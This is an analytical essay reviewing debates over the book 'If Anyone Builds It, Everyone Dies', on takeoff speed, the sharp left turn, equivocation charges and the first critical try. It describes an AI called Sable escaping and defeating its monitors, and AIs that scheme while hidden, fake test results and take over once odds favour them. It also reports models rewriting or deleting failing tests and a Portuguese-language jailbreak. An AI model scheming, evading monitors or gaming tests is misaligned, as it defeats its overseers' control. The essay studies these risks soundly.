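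This version is narrower. She thinks there is a pretty strong argument that gradual progress might keep people safe, though she doesn't think it definitely will. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, set out to show that nothing anyone now plans to do can work. She would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because success depends partly on who is trying to stop it. AIs might exceed human experts across a huge range of abilities and still be unable to defeat humanity alone. The outcome would then depend on how people respond, perhaps with the help of other AIs. The biologists she had spoken to were extremely sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in takeover stories without many slow experiments in the real world.

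A defender of the book agreed with part of this. The defender wrote that the book contains no argument that building a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and that it would be strange for a reader to pick up Yudkowsky's level of confidence from it.

### Sable

The discussion then turned to Sable, the AI in the book's scenario. A company called Galvanic sets Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out that it wants new skills and can get them by changing its own weights. It also gets around its training against breaking out of its data centre, and eventually takes over.

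As Collier described it, Sable wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape, and can then carry out a takeover within months. If Sable's abilities were a more intense version of what models such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 had already shown, she asked, why wouldn't the lessons people had learned from those models help them contain it? If Sable was instead radically new, she argued, the story contained exactly the discontinuity that its authors say they don't need.

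One commenter on Harms's post argued for continuity, saying that Sable has the same general ability as its predecessors to keep generating ways to solve a problem until one works. The same tendency led versions of Claude to rewrite tests so that they would pass. With far more computing power, the commenter argued, this tendency naturally leads an AI to get around its safeguards if they block a solution.

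Another commenter thought that every sentence in Collier's summary of the plot might be false. Three technical advances separate Sable from earlier models, and the commenter compared them with the changes between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had learned to use tools, practised reasoning on a wide range of problems with checkable answers, and trained on data that another AI produced. Big training runs often combine several such advances. Sable does most of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of English, but Galvanic's engineers designed it that way. Earlier AIs in the story had also thought about how to avoid retraining. The commenter considered the plot somewhat more discontinuous than the most likely future, perhaps at the 80th percentile of weirdness.

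Collier conceded that the engineers had introduced the non-English reasoning. But Sable then develops a way of thinking that its makers didn't anticipate and can't read, and no earlier AI in the story had deliberately edited itself during training to become smarter. The commenter accepted that succeeding at such self-editing was a new capability.

A third commenter thought that a corrected version of Collier's claim still supported her point. In the story, a new way of thinking both makes Sable more capable and defeats the tools for overseeing it, and a more continuous story might not have had both at once. But the commenter didn't think the argument needed this coincidence. An update could scramble an AI's reasoning so that its monitors could no longer interpret it, without making the AI more capable. Or an earnest AI might develop a sense of humour, and a monitor that couldn't recognise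 sarcasm would then misinterpret its sarcastic thoughts. Both examples fit the breakdown reading without a jump in capabilities, so Collier may be right about the story but wrong about what the argument requires.

Without a jump, Yudkowsky and Soares would need another reason to think that developers won't repair the oversight in time. The commenter who had disputed Collier's summary argued that safeguards have failed unexpectedly many times, and doubted that people would get it right this time. In 2022, for example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

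Collier thought this was more compelling than the argument in the book. She replied that supervision has also often worked, and that developers had solved many of the known problems, including Sydney. She said others came from companies' incentives and looked fixable with current techniques. She took the record as a reason for great care, because the margin for error will shrink, but not as proof that failure was inevitable. The commenter attributed the failures to the difficulty of the problems rather than to incompetence, since talented people had worked on them for years.

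Collier also objected to the vocabulary Yudkowsky and Soares use, which makes safeguards shallow and "clever tricks" and Sable's capabilities deep. The capabilities are bound to win a contest described in this way, but she pointed out that this is only a choice of adjectives. She took them to mean that beyond a certain threshold, an AI will overcome any constraint people try to put on it. The commenter agreed that this was their view and said they argue for it at length in the preceding chapter.

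If they do, they have defended at least part of what Collier calls an unspoken assumption, and she would have to show that the defence is bad. The commenter offered to go through those arguments with her, but the two went on discussing past failures instead.

*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* defends the scenario against the same objection, which the philosopher William MacAskill had also raised. It distinguishes an AI's intelligence, which may grow gradually, from the abilities people care about, such as whether it can outwit humanity. A high jumper who improves by a centimetre a month will one day clear a bar she has always knocked down. Her strength and technique improve gradually, but her ability to clear that bar comes suddenly. Her coach could have predicted it, though, and most of what he learned at lower heights still applies. This kind of suddenness therefore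 doesn't make lessons from earlier AIs useless.

### The discontinuity, if not FOOM

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question on a discussion forum, collects complaints like Collier's from several reviewers. Scott Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single AI going from harmless to scary too fast for anyone to notice. He doesn't really understand why they expect this, and refers his readers to their writing on the sharp left turn. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assume that a sharp threshold separates superintelligent AI from everything before it.

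The questioner reasons that if a superintelligence is only slightly ahead of people, fairly good alignment will be enough, and if it arrives gradually, people can adjust its alignment as they go. Only a sudden leap to something far beyond human ability would, in this view, rule out both. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares hold that alignment will fail even if progress is gradual, so the questioner asks what the discontinuity is supposed to be.

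One answer was that the abrupt change comes from the AI's situation. Earlier AIs may have been scheming against their developers for a long time without getting caught, since training against scheming might just produce AIs that hide it better. The first version that is able to take over then does so, and that ability is the only thing about it that has to be new. This is also the first real test of the developers' methods for detecting scheming, and if the methods fail, the developers don't get another chance.

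Another reply mentioned the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold rubber seals failed to contain the hot gas in a booster rocket. The seals either hold or they don't, so safety engineering can fail suddenly even when everything leading up to the failure is gradual. The example also partly supports the other side, because engineers had evidence that could have prevented the failure. They had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and some of them argued against launching in the cold.

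The questioner accepted that such a discontinuity might happen, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares need it to be almost certain. For the scheming story to come true, an AI must have its own intentions, these must be malign, and it must conceal them successfully. Each assumption would have to be well over 90% likely to support near-certain doom. The commenter defending the scheming story agreed that this much confidence is unjustified.

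Hidden scheming could therefore replace FOOM, though its defender in this exchange didn't think it could support near-certainty. The questioner, like Collier and Barak, alleges a missing premise, not a change of meaning.

### Accusations of switching claims

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, does accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of switching between claims. In his review, he distinguishes two versions of their book's title. The caveated version is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like those available today, everyone dies. Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to this version. The uncaveated version drops the condition about techniques. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares often state the caveated version but also frequently state or imply the uncaveated one, and that he has "a huge problem with equivocating" between them.

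Shlegeris sees two ways to get from the modest premises to the extreme conclusions. The first is to argue that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, either because it is coming very soon or because weaker AIs will have little effect before then. Shlegeris used to argue this himself, before he changed his mind about the speed of takeoff, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing it now. The second is to accept that the world may look very different and claim that the differences won't change the outcome. He thinks this is their view and that they are confident in it, but in his opinion they say almost nothing in the book to support it.

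He expects the differences to matter a great deal. By the time anyone can build a superintelligence, researchers may have had powerful AIs for a while and may be much more used to seeing them do unintended things with noticeably bad consequences. He thinks most of the effort to reduce risk should go into using opportunities like these. He still recommends the book, and he would fully accept the weaker thesis that it is pretty unclear whether humanity will survive.

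If Shlegeris has read the book correctly, its argument fits Stoneham's description of equivocation well. "If anyone builds it" can mean building it with today's techniques or building it at all, and the book's reasons support the claim only in the first sense. But the conclusion that no present plan can succeed needs something closer to the second sense, because the plans involve developing better techniques.

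Collier reads the same book differently. The defender who had agreed with her about certainty also described a "motte argument", according to which Yudkowsky and Soares only mean that everyone will die given current alignment techniques. The defender called this dumb, because what matters is whether alignment techniques will be good enough when someone builds a superintelligence. Collier replied that the book, to its credit, doesn't retreat to that argument. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do try to show that future techniques will be inadequate, but do so poorly. If she is right, they defend one bold claim throughout, with a weak argument.

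Shlegeris made a related accusation during an online discussion of a story about a dragon, which Yudkowsky had told to show that gradual progress wouldn't remove the danger. Shlegeris was trying to discuss what would happen if AI capabilities did grow gradually. In a remark quoted in the forum question, he said the people he was arguing with seemed to "constantly vacillate" between saying that something is true and saying that it would be true even with gradual progress. Evidence for the first claim may not support the second. But he was referring to several people, and some of the vacillation may have come from different people making different claims.

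Christiano makes the most precise accusation, in a passage that MacAskill quotes in his review. He says that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between two claims about the first critical try, the first test of alignment on an AI capable of takeover. One is that people have to get alignment right on that try. The other is that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano agrees with the first claim and disagrees with the second.

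When Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets one shot, they could mean that failure can't be undone or that there is no chance to practise first. A surgeon performing her first heart transplant has one shot only in the first sense, because she can't undo a fatal mistake but has spent years practising on other operations. The irreversibility of failure supports the first sense, but the claim that present research can't help needs something like the second. Collier's review has a similar problem when it says that continuous progress would give people more than one shot, since it would instead give them more practice before an attempt whose failure can't be undone.

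Duncan Sabien, a writer who endorses the book, has rejected a motte-and-bailey charge against it, arguing that the disputed statement doesn't conflict with the book's position. That isn't enough to answer the charge, because a modest claim can be consistent with an extreme one without supporting it.

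## The reply that one definite claim was meant all along

Defenders of Soares and Yudkowsky reply that the claim was specific and strong from the start, and that critics mistook it for something vaguer. On this account, nobody retreated from a bold claim to a safer one, as the motte-and-bailey charge requires. Readers can check this against the texts, since a qualification that an author wrote before anyone objected isn't a retreat. But the reply answers only the motte-and-bailey charge, because an author can equivocate within a single paragraph before anyone challenges it.

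The clearest complaint about misreading comes from the AI Alignment Forum reviewer who explains the turn as a process in which training replaces an AI's goals. The reviewer insists that the turn is "not a simple observation" and had often been surprised that people in the field had read Soares's post but "somehow completely missed" the part about how alignment breaks.

If that's right, a critic who grants that capabilities generalize further, and asks why this should kill anyone, has missed the rest of the argument. The reviewer doesn't blame only readers, and suggests that intuitions about optimization may be hard to convey or that the post may not be well written. Soares wasn't "terribly happy" with it either, and published it because he thought it was better than nothing. He also begins the final statement of his position with the comparison between capabilities and alignment, so people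 who remember the post by that comparison are remembering his stated position.

The reviewer's version is also more specific than the original. Soares writes about a well that capabilities slide into and an AI's reasons to avoid shutdown, but never describes stages of training in which one set of goals replaces another. The review is therefore good evidence that the modest comparison was never the whole claim, but weaker evidence that everyone who used the phrase had one mechanism in mind.

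### Soares's footnotes

Soares anticipated some of the misunderstandings. In one footnote, he imagines a reader asking whether he means recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps making itself smarter. He answers that this is one way to take the turn, but not what he means. Humans outstrip the other animals even though they can't redesign their own minds. He means an AI whose intelligence is broad enough to make it a threat, "the sort of thing that humans have and chimps don't".

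Soares explicitly denies that the 2022 argument needs FOOM, so anyone who says it does has to address that denial. But "sharp left turn" still has two meanings in the post. In this footnote, the turn is a change in capabilities alone. It has the same meaning where Soares talks about keeping a system aligned "through that sharp left turn", which would make no sense if failing alignment were part of the definition. In another footnote, he says that "full superintelligence without a sharp left turn" would convince him he was wrong. A superintelligence has intelligence general enough to be dangerous, so here the turn must include something more, either a leap or a loss of alignment. The ambiguity does little harm in the post, because Soares gives a separate reason to expect alignment to fail. It could do more harm if someone showed only that AIs will become dangerously capable and then said that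 a sharp left turn was coming.

In the second of these footnotes, Soares answers an imaginary reader who calls the whole view unfalsifiable. He says he is naming in advance some evidence that he won't count against it, partly so that he can refer back to the post when people crow and ask him to update. His main example is that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He compares this to chimps following human cues more easily than squirrels do. That doesn't imply that, if both were made more intelligent, the chimp would be more likely than the squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat purely to spread its genes.

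A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. So might seeing AIs pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can't say which thresholds and hopes he'll recognise them when he sees them. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it's too late, because most of the advance warning he expects has already arrived. These commitments count against the suspicion that he changes what he means. But he is much more precise about what wouldn't change his mind than about what would, so his claim could have a single meaning and still be very hard to test.

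Soares is least definite about speed. In the body of the post, capabilities "leap forward", but in the summary they only generalize further than alignment. To defend the leap, he points to how sharply humans departed from the trends among animals. He then lists the usual responses: that natural selection didn't optimize very intelligently, that humans weren't so far above the trend, or that their advantage was simply the invention of culture, and nothing within that culture could beat them in the same way. He answers none of these. "Rather than arguing further here", he says that failing to believe in the hard problem is one surefire way to avoid tackling it.

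Another remark suggests that Soares wasn't thinking of a single night. He expects that people will have to master general intelligence before they have had much time to work with it, because they seem likely to kill themselves by accident "within a few years" of having the first AGIs. The turn itself might take much less time. Still, Soares says that this lack of practice alone is not enough to undermine his hope.

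### A reader who pictured it overnight

Soares doesn't say how long the turn would take, so readers supply their own figure. When the reader who pictured an overnight disaster objected, Byrnes quoted a passage from his review saying that he expected a transition more gradual than a single training run. On a quick reading, this looks like a retreat from a frightening claim to a milder one, but Byrnes had made the milder claim before the reader objected.

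The confusion arose because the reader was responding to arguments he'd seen elsewhere about scaling, which means improving AIs by adding computing power and data. Byrnes had first summarized the reader's view, uncharitably by his own admission, as the belief that there will never be a turn because there hasn't been one yet. The reader replied that he meant only speed. A few rounds later he reread the review, found that he basically agreed with its passage on timing, and said that AIs learning on their own scared him too. Neither person had equivocated, but someone who took the overnight disaster and the gradual transition for two statements of one doctrine would think they had.

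### Yudkowsky's list

In his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky reaches a bolder conclusion than Soares does, but with more qualifications. By calling alignment lethally difficult, he means that any powerful AGI people are on course to build with "the techniques we actually have" is roughly certain to kill everyone. He isn't asking for provable safety or an AI with perfect values. He also thinks success is possible in principle, since people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work. So the condition about present techniques, which can look like a way to avoid objections in the 2025 book, had already appeared in the 2022 list.

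Besides its hedges, the item on speed has a condition. Yudkowsky says he expects many problems to appear at about the same time after a sharp gain in capability, given "insufficient foresight by the operators". His example doesn't fit a sudden breakdown well. He says humans didn't stop serving the end that evolution had selected them for as soon as they took up farming, about 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans. The break came later, with contraception and other technology, in a burst that was very fast by evolution's standards. In this version a species can be generally intelligent for a long time before its alignment fails, whereas Soares has capabilities leap and alignment fail at the same time.

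Yudkowsky also words the central comparison in two ways. In item 21, capabilities generalize further than alignment once they "start to generalize far". In item 22, they do so once they "start to generalize at all". A chatbot that learned to follow instructions in English and then follows them in French has generalized, but not far. Researchers can therefore test the item 22 version on existing AIs, while the item 21 version might not apply until AIs are much more capable. Yudkowsky calls his list poorly organized, and the difference is probably loose phrasing. But anyone who used evidence for one version to support the other would be equivocating.

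Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try blurs having only one attempt with being unable to learn beforehand, but this complaint doesn't fit the list. Yudkowsky writes there that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but can't learn from a mistake that has killed everyone. He argues separately that the information may not be enough, because some problems will appear only in very intelligent AIs. One such problem is an AI behaving well to deceive its developers. He reasons that if this problem is typical in how early it appears, around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after this one. He also expects too little time, because about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

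Yudkowsky also accuses optimists of equivocating. One approach to alignment is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to correct it. Another is to build an AI that has different goals but lets people correct it. He thinks each approach fails for its own reasons, and that someone who switches between them can become confused about whether alignment has to be difficult.

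Sabien, who works for MIRI but says he can't speak for Yudkowsky with authority, thinks the central claim has stayed the same since long before these texts were written. He says Yudkowsky was always fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. He compares this to playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program that you can expect to win even though you can't easily predict its moves. This is a fair answer to critics who treat every wrong guess about AI technology as a change of position. But as an argument for doom, it assumes that a future AI will be trying to beat us, as Stockfish is, and that is the point in dispute.

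### "Anything remotely like current techniques"

The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes conditions that the title omits. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and based on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They say this is not hyperbole.

Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book on the forum LessWrong, calls this a "(relatively) narrow claim". Raemon concedes that the book is slightly unclear about what counts as a current technique, but takes it to mean any method that grows an AI through a lot of opaque training, so that nobody can confidently guess how powerful the next version will be or how it will handle unusual cases. On this reading, someone who expects researchers to understand AI much better by the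 time superintelligence is built, or to stop growing AIs in this way, doesn't disagree with the thesis. The call to shut down superintelligence development is a separate thesis, which a person can reject while accepting the first.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that this was a motte-and-bailey. The motte, the claim that is easier to defend, is that everyone dies if people scale up today's methods and build a superintelligence directly, without understanding AI any better. The bailey, the broader claim, is that everyone dies on the current trajectory unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. Greenblatt thought that Yudkowsky and Soares plainly intended the broader claim. He expected people to have a huge amount of help from weaker AIs before anyone built a superintelligence, so the methods probably wouldn't be today's, though he didn't assume they would be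 safer. Raemon admitted that the phrasing had been "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish", but said that the words "anything like" still set a high bar, so ordinary progress at the current rate would not count as a different understanding.

Greenblatt then asked whether the thesis would still apply if a million AIs somewhat smarter than humans had each spent 100 years on the problem. Another commenter doubted that anyone could get so much work out of AIs without first slowing down. Greenblatt himself estimated that about a fiftieth of that work would remove most of the risk, though he said he hadn't analysed the question properly. The exchange shows how broadly "remotely like" can be read. The thesis is extremely strong if the phrase covers methods that AIs invent over millions of years of combined work, but otherwise it may not apply to the situation that people will actually face.

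In a footnote to *The title is reasonable*, Raemon reads the book's thesis quite narrowly. He agrees it's fair to complain that Yudkowsky blurs the two claims about the first critical try, but he doesn't think this affects the thesis. If people survive because they learned useful things, he says, then they weren't acting on anything near the current understanding. On this reading, almost no good news about alignment research would count against the thesis, so the thesis can't show that the research will fail.

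Soares commented under Raemon's post without falling back on the narrow reading. He argued that people "predictably won't learn enough" to get from the stage where they can learn from mistakes to the stage where a mistake is fatal. He doubted that large amounts of labour from weak AIs would add up to a solution, that finding a problem would enable people to fix it, and that humans could tell when the work was on the right track. He acknowledged that the book discusses such plans in less depth than critics might want, and said he didn't see enough hope in them to say more to a lay audience.

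Max Harms of MIRI, who wrote *Contra Collier on IABIED*, appears to be the defender who described the "motte argument" about current techniques to Collier and called it dumb. He wrote that it might be easy to see that a godlike superintelligence with the wrong goals would squash humanity, but not to know how far alignment science will have come when someone first builds one. He thought the book argued that superintelligence will kill everyone but didn't prove that this is obvious. Another commenter preferred to say "it's obvious, unless we were to learn new surprising information".

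In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms explains that the "it" in the book's title is "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world". On that reading, the title is nearly true by definition, and the book still has to show that everyone who tries to build a superintelligence will get one of that kind. Collier made this point in reply, objecting that the definition contains hidden assumptions that need a defence. Raemon defines "it" as any AI smart enough to defeat humanity, whatever its goals, which makes the title much harder to prove.

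### Verdicts

Soares does not equivocate in his 2022 post. His summary is weaker than his conclusion, but he argues separately that a capable AI will have reasons to resist its training, and he cites how humans departed from animal trends as evidence of a leap. The second argument is weak, and he drops it as soon as people answer it. His critics are right that he hasn't established a leap. He is also partly responsible for their confusion, because he summarized a prediction of ruin as a comparison.

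Yudkowsky doesn't equivocate about speed in his list either. He states the claim about speed and the comparison in separate items, hedges the claim about speed, and gives further reasons why people may lack the information or the time to recover. Overconfidence is a better charge against him. Steps that "seem likely" and "may" happen can't make a disaster nearly certain, so his confidence has to rest mostly on the other items, and he gives many of them only a few sentences.

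The book comes closest to equivocating. Yudkowsky and Soares put the condition about current techniques in the thesis itself, so it isn't a retreat, but they leave it out of the title. They also want to show that no existing plan will work, which requires an argument about the techniques people will have later. Soares's replies to Greenblatt show that he has such an argument, and this is enough to clear him and Yudkowsky of equivocation. But it doesn't answer Shlegeris's complaint that the book says very little about how the world will have changed, and Soares more or less concedes that he left much of this out on purpose.

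Among the defenders, Byrnes did not equivocate, since he had described the slower transition in writing before anyone objected. Harms rejects the safe reading when it's available to him, although his definition of "it" would let someone else assume what they need to prove. Raemon retreats to a narrower claim and admits this when Greenblatt points it out. So the clearest motte (an easier claim to fall back on) in these texts comes from a defender of the book, and Soares himself declined to use it.

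## The reply that gradual progress does not remove the danger

Soares never established that capabilities will leap, but he and his colleagues also argue that people will probably lose control even if each AI is only a little more capable than the last. Yudkowsky took this position when he told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. If he is right, critics who demand evidence of a leap are attacking a premise that the conclusion doesn't need.

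The defence rests on the first critical try, when alignment first has to hold in a takeover-capable AI.

### The argument in steps

A compact statement of the argument appears in MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to extinction risk from AI written mainly by Rob Bensinger, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe. Set out in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers get AIs to behave by trial and error. They try something, watch it fail, and fix it.
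2. Once an AI can take over, some failures kill everyone, so nobody can learn from them.
3. The methods that developers use on the first such AI therefore have to work straight away.
4. Many of the problems that matter at that stage don't appear in weaker, safe AIs, so failures in weaker AIs teach too little about takeover-capable ones.
5. Tests can't fill the gap, because an AI with no real chance to take over has good reason to behave well.
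6. The methods will therefore very probably fail.

The first three steps apply whether progress is fast or slow, and many of the critics, including Christiano, accept them. The case for pessimism depends on the fourth step, the claim that researchers can learn too little from weaker AIs. Needing to succeed on the first try is not enough to justify pessimism. A bridge also has to hold the first time traffic crosses it, and most bridges do, because engineers learn what they need from other bridges and from testing materials.

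MIRI states that claim in one sentence and supports it mainly with the point about tests. MIRI argues that giving a candidate power in a board game, while they know they're being watched, shows nothing about whether they would abuse real power. Lying low until there is a chance to seize power is obvious enough that even fairly unintelligent people can manage it. A good enough theory of intelligence might let researchers predict from an AI's behaviour in training what it would do with real power, but nobody has such a theory, and the only way to test one fully would be to give an AI that power.

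A commenter under *The Problem* explained why this is worse than ordinary engineering. A crash test is good evidence about a car because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the one tested. Satellites are harder to test because no vacuum chamber on Earth removes gravity. Many satellites fail, though many others work the first time. The problem would be worse if a satellite ran different code in test mode and launch mode, and the law let engineers test it only in test mode. A superintelligence would be like that satellite if it could tell a real opportunity from a fake one.

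### Incentives that flip

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that improves smoothly could still turn dangerous abruptly, in an online discussion of Christiano's essay on the speed of takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had argued that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a merely very powerful one, which will already be changing the world. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI that hides what it is doing from its programmers. Before there is an AI that can hide everything, there will be one, perhaps only two hours earlier, that can hide 95% of it. The earlier AI does nothing, to avoid getting caught, and the later one strikes because it can hide everything.

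An AI's behaviour can change a lot when its ability barely does. Suppose an AI would gain G from a successful takeover and lose L from a failed one, compared with carrying on as it is. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worthwhile only when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means p must exceed L ÷ (G + L). If L is nine times G, the threshold is 90%. An AI whose chances improve by one percentage point a month will behave perfectly at 89% and try to take over two months later, at 91%.

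Unlike in Soares's OpenMind story, the AI's goals don't change in this example. It was never aligned, and its developers mistook caution for alignment.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms describes a variant that would leave developers with even less to find. An AI that can't take over may not think about doing so, because such thoughts don't help it achieve its goals. The first AI that could succeed might then also be the first to put much effort into scheming. Harms adds that this might not happen, and that people he has heard from disagree about how closely the first dangerous AI will resemble today's.

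Yudkowsky gave Christiano two other reasons why a slightly worse AI might have much less impact. An AI built on 19 of 20 necessary insights may be much less than 95% as intelligent. And an AI that improves itself could behave like a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but keeps growing if each produces 1.001. Both are arguments for a jump in capabilities, so someone who has granted that there won't be one can use only the point about incentives, of the three.

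Christiano expected AIs to become useful gradually. Bad coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, until AI doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research. Another doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. Even with such gradual progress, an AI's incentives could still flip at the end. But researchers would have many AIs to study beforehand, including some that tried to hide things and did it badly.

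Yudkowsky expected such AIs too. He predicted that an early AI would partly understand its situation and avoid some of the things its operators would object to, and that the operators would be delighted with how good it was. If they recognised the warning, they would try to align the AI and fail, and if they stopped there, somebody else would go ahead. So even on his account, some evidence arrives before the first critical try, but people misread it or can't act on it. That is a weaker claim than that the evidence doesn't exist, and it depends on how people behave as well as on how AIs do.

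### A requirement that rises

The raised-requirement reading doesn't require alignment to get worse, because the harm a flaw does depends on what the AI can do. MIRI points out that many goals are safe in a weak AI but dangerous in one capable enough to pursue them to the limit.

An AI's goals may differ from its developers' goals, and there is a limit to how large a difference humanity could survive. As AIs improve, the difference might stay the same or even shrink. If the limit shrinks faster, it will eventually fall below the difference, even though neither changes suddenly.

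A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reappraisal of Yudkowsky's 2022 list by a blogger called lc, describes how gradual progress could become dangerous from a developer's point of view. One model seems fairly harmless, and the safety techniques work on it. The next is the same, and the one after that is probably all right. The following model fakes its test results until the company deploys it internally, then tampers with later training runs and escapes. In this scenario, capabilities rise at a constant rate, but the danger stays near zero for a long time before it begins to climb.

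lc himself finds small steps reassuring. Nobody needs the methods that aligned GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4, he argues, because developers only have to cope with the change from each model to the next. Like Clymer, William MacAskill hopes that each AI can help to align the next. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the period when this would happen, which he considers the crucial one.

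But one step in such a chain takes developers from an AI that can't take over to one that can. That step may add no more capability than the others, but its consequences are much bigger. lc grants that an AI able to take over has different options and might behave differently. However, the crossing of t and d doesn't show that developers will fail to reduce d in time, or how small t has to become. If t never gets close to zero, fairly good alignment might always be enough.

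### Safeguards that hold until they fail

A safeguard can also work completely until it fails completely, like the rubber seals that failed in the cold on the space shuttle *Challenger*. The questioner in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* rejected this picture of alignment. He said that nobody talks about solving car safety once and for all, because engineers make cars steadily safer and cars only need to be safe enough. A commenter answered that detecting a scheming AI is different, because developers who miss even one of the ways it can hide its intentions will lose control.

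Which of them is right depends on how the safeguards combine. A participant in the discussion under *The Problem* pointed out that an AI watched by several monitors has to get past all of them, whereas the developers need only one alarm to shut it down. If five monitors each miss a third of all plots and their failures are independent, only about one plot in 243 gets past all five.

Failures are often not independent, though. The joint that leaked on *Challenger* had a backup O-ring, but the cold had stiffened both rings. Redundant safeguards protect very well against accidents but less well against a scheming AI, because it could search for a plot that all five monitors miss.

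### The dragon

Shlegeris objected in the same discussion that MIRI's argument doesn't work if progress is gradual. He singled out the passage about the first critical try, in which MIRI says that people will have "little time to iterate" and no experience of solving the problem on weaker systems. Both claims would be less true if AIs spent several years near human level.

Yudkowsky answered with a story about a dragon. Suppose you are raising a dragon in your city, and it will one day be powerful enough to defeat your army and burn the city down. You can get plenty of experience with it while it is small, but when it is big enough to kill you, what you learned has to carry over correctly the first time. This is still true if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons with different owners, growing at slightly different rates. In each case there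 is a gap between dragons that can't kill you and dragons that can.

Shlegeris agreed that nobody can cross this gap without some risk. But Yudkowsky claimed that people would probably fail to cross it, and the story gives no reason to expect that. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. To show that a safety method will fail under new conditions, someone has to say what about those conditions would make it fail.

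He then distinguished the moment when AIs begin plotting against people from the moment when they become so much better than people at everything that a plot would succeed. The story treats these as the same moment. If plotting begins long after AIs reach that level, people can ask for help from AIs that are more capable than they are and not hostile. If it begins long before, people can catch weak plotters and test which remedies work. Dragon breeders whose hatchlings plotted long before they could burn anything would have many generations to breed the plotting out.

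The dragon story is most frightening if AIs become able to plot at nearly the same point as they become able to overpower humanity. Shlegeris saw no strong argument that this would happen, and noted that individual humans can plot but can't overpower humanity. He didn't think his own arguments were very robust, only that the dragon story was no answer to them. He also conceded that in the most worrying case, where AIs are already working against their developers, whether anyone sees a problem is closely tied to whether a takeover would succeed, so good behaviour beforehand is little evidence that the AIs are safe.

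One commenter objected that if plotting appears in AIs far weaker than the dangerous ones, a remedy that works on the weak AIs would still have to work on much stronger ones. This is a fair objection to anyone who plans to stop experimenting early. But if progress is gradual, there would be AIs of every strength in between, and developers could keep testing the remedy on them.

### Two dozen changes

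Yudkowsky then argued that the leap would probably fail even with gradual progress. Suppose two dozen things change between the AIs whose failures people can observe and those whose failures kill the observers. Twelve of the changes show early signs that people notice, and people anticipate and look for another six. The last six surprise them and cause a third of the solutions they have invented and tested to stop working, which Yudkowsky concluded would kill them.

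The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on two assumptions. Yudkowsky assumes any single failed solution is fatal, which isn't true if the solutions back each other up. He also assumes there are many separate things to get right.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* questions the second assumption in a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and a doubter called Simplicia. Simplicia points out that anyone can make success look unlikely by dividing it into enough parts. If 24 things must all go right and each has an independent 95% chance, the chance that all of them do is only 29%. For the overall chance to be 90%, each would need a chance of about 99.6%, which sounds overconfident. Someone could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever build a program that makes pleasing pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right.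 Such programs exist because these aren't independent problems, and a network that learns one is well on the way to learning the others. Yudkowsky himself has criticised this style of argument when other people used it, but Doomimir replies only that it's a stupid question.

A commenter on the dialogue defended the arithmetic, since multiplying probabilities is correct as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The commenter also suggested evidence to look for. If a team notices and fixes problem A, then B, then C, this is a reason to expect that it won't prevent problem D. A team that has prevented each problem deserves more confidence. By this standard, a long record of successful repairs counts against success on the first critical try, when repair isn't possible.

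When Shlegeris asked why two dozen things should change, Yudkowsky's examples included AIs becoming smarter than any individual human, AIs becoming smarter than humanity, and each generation of AIs writing the next. These are real changes, but if progress is gradual, they should mostly come one at a time, with a chance to adjust after each. They would all arrive at once only if progress were fast compared with the time people need to respond, so the argument still depends on at least some of the speed it was supposed to do without.

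Yudkowsky also pointed out that Anthropic's Sonnet model was already deleting tests that its code didn't pass, and that no worldwide halt had followed. Shlegeris replied that people had predicted this kind of cheating for years. If researchers found methods that reduced it, and those methods kept working until AIs could more or less replace AI researchers, he would expect the methods to still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. But he would start to expect surprises at every level if each tenfold increase brought strange new behaviour that nobody could find in weaker models, even when they knew what to look for.

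Yudkowsky thought that what people could have found in weaker models was irrelevant, because the future depends on what they actually find. This is reasonable as a forecast. But the dragon analogy was supposed to show that even a slow, careful keeper would probably die, and the carelessness of real keepers can't show that.

### What extra time would buy

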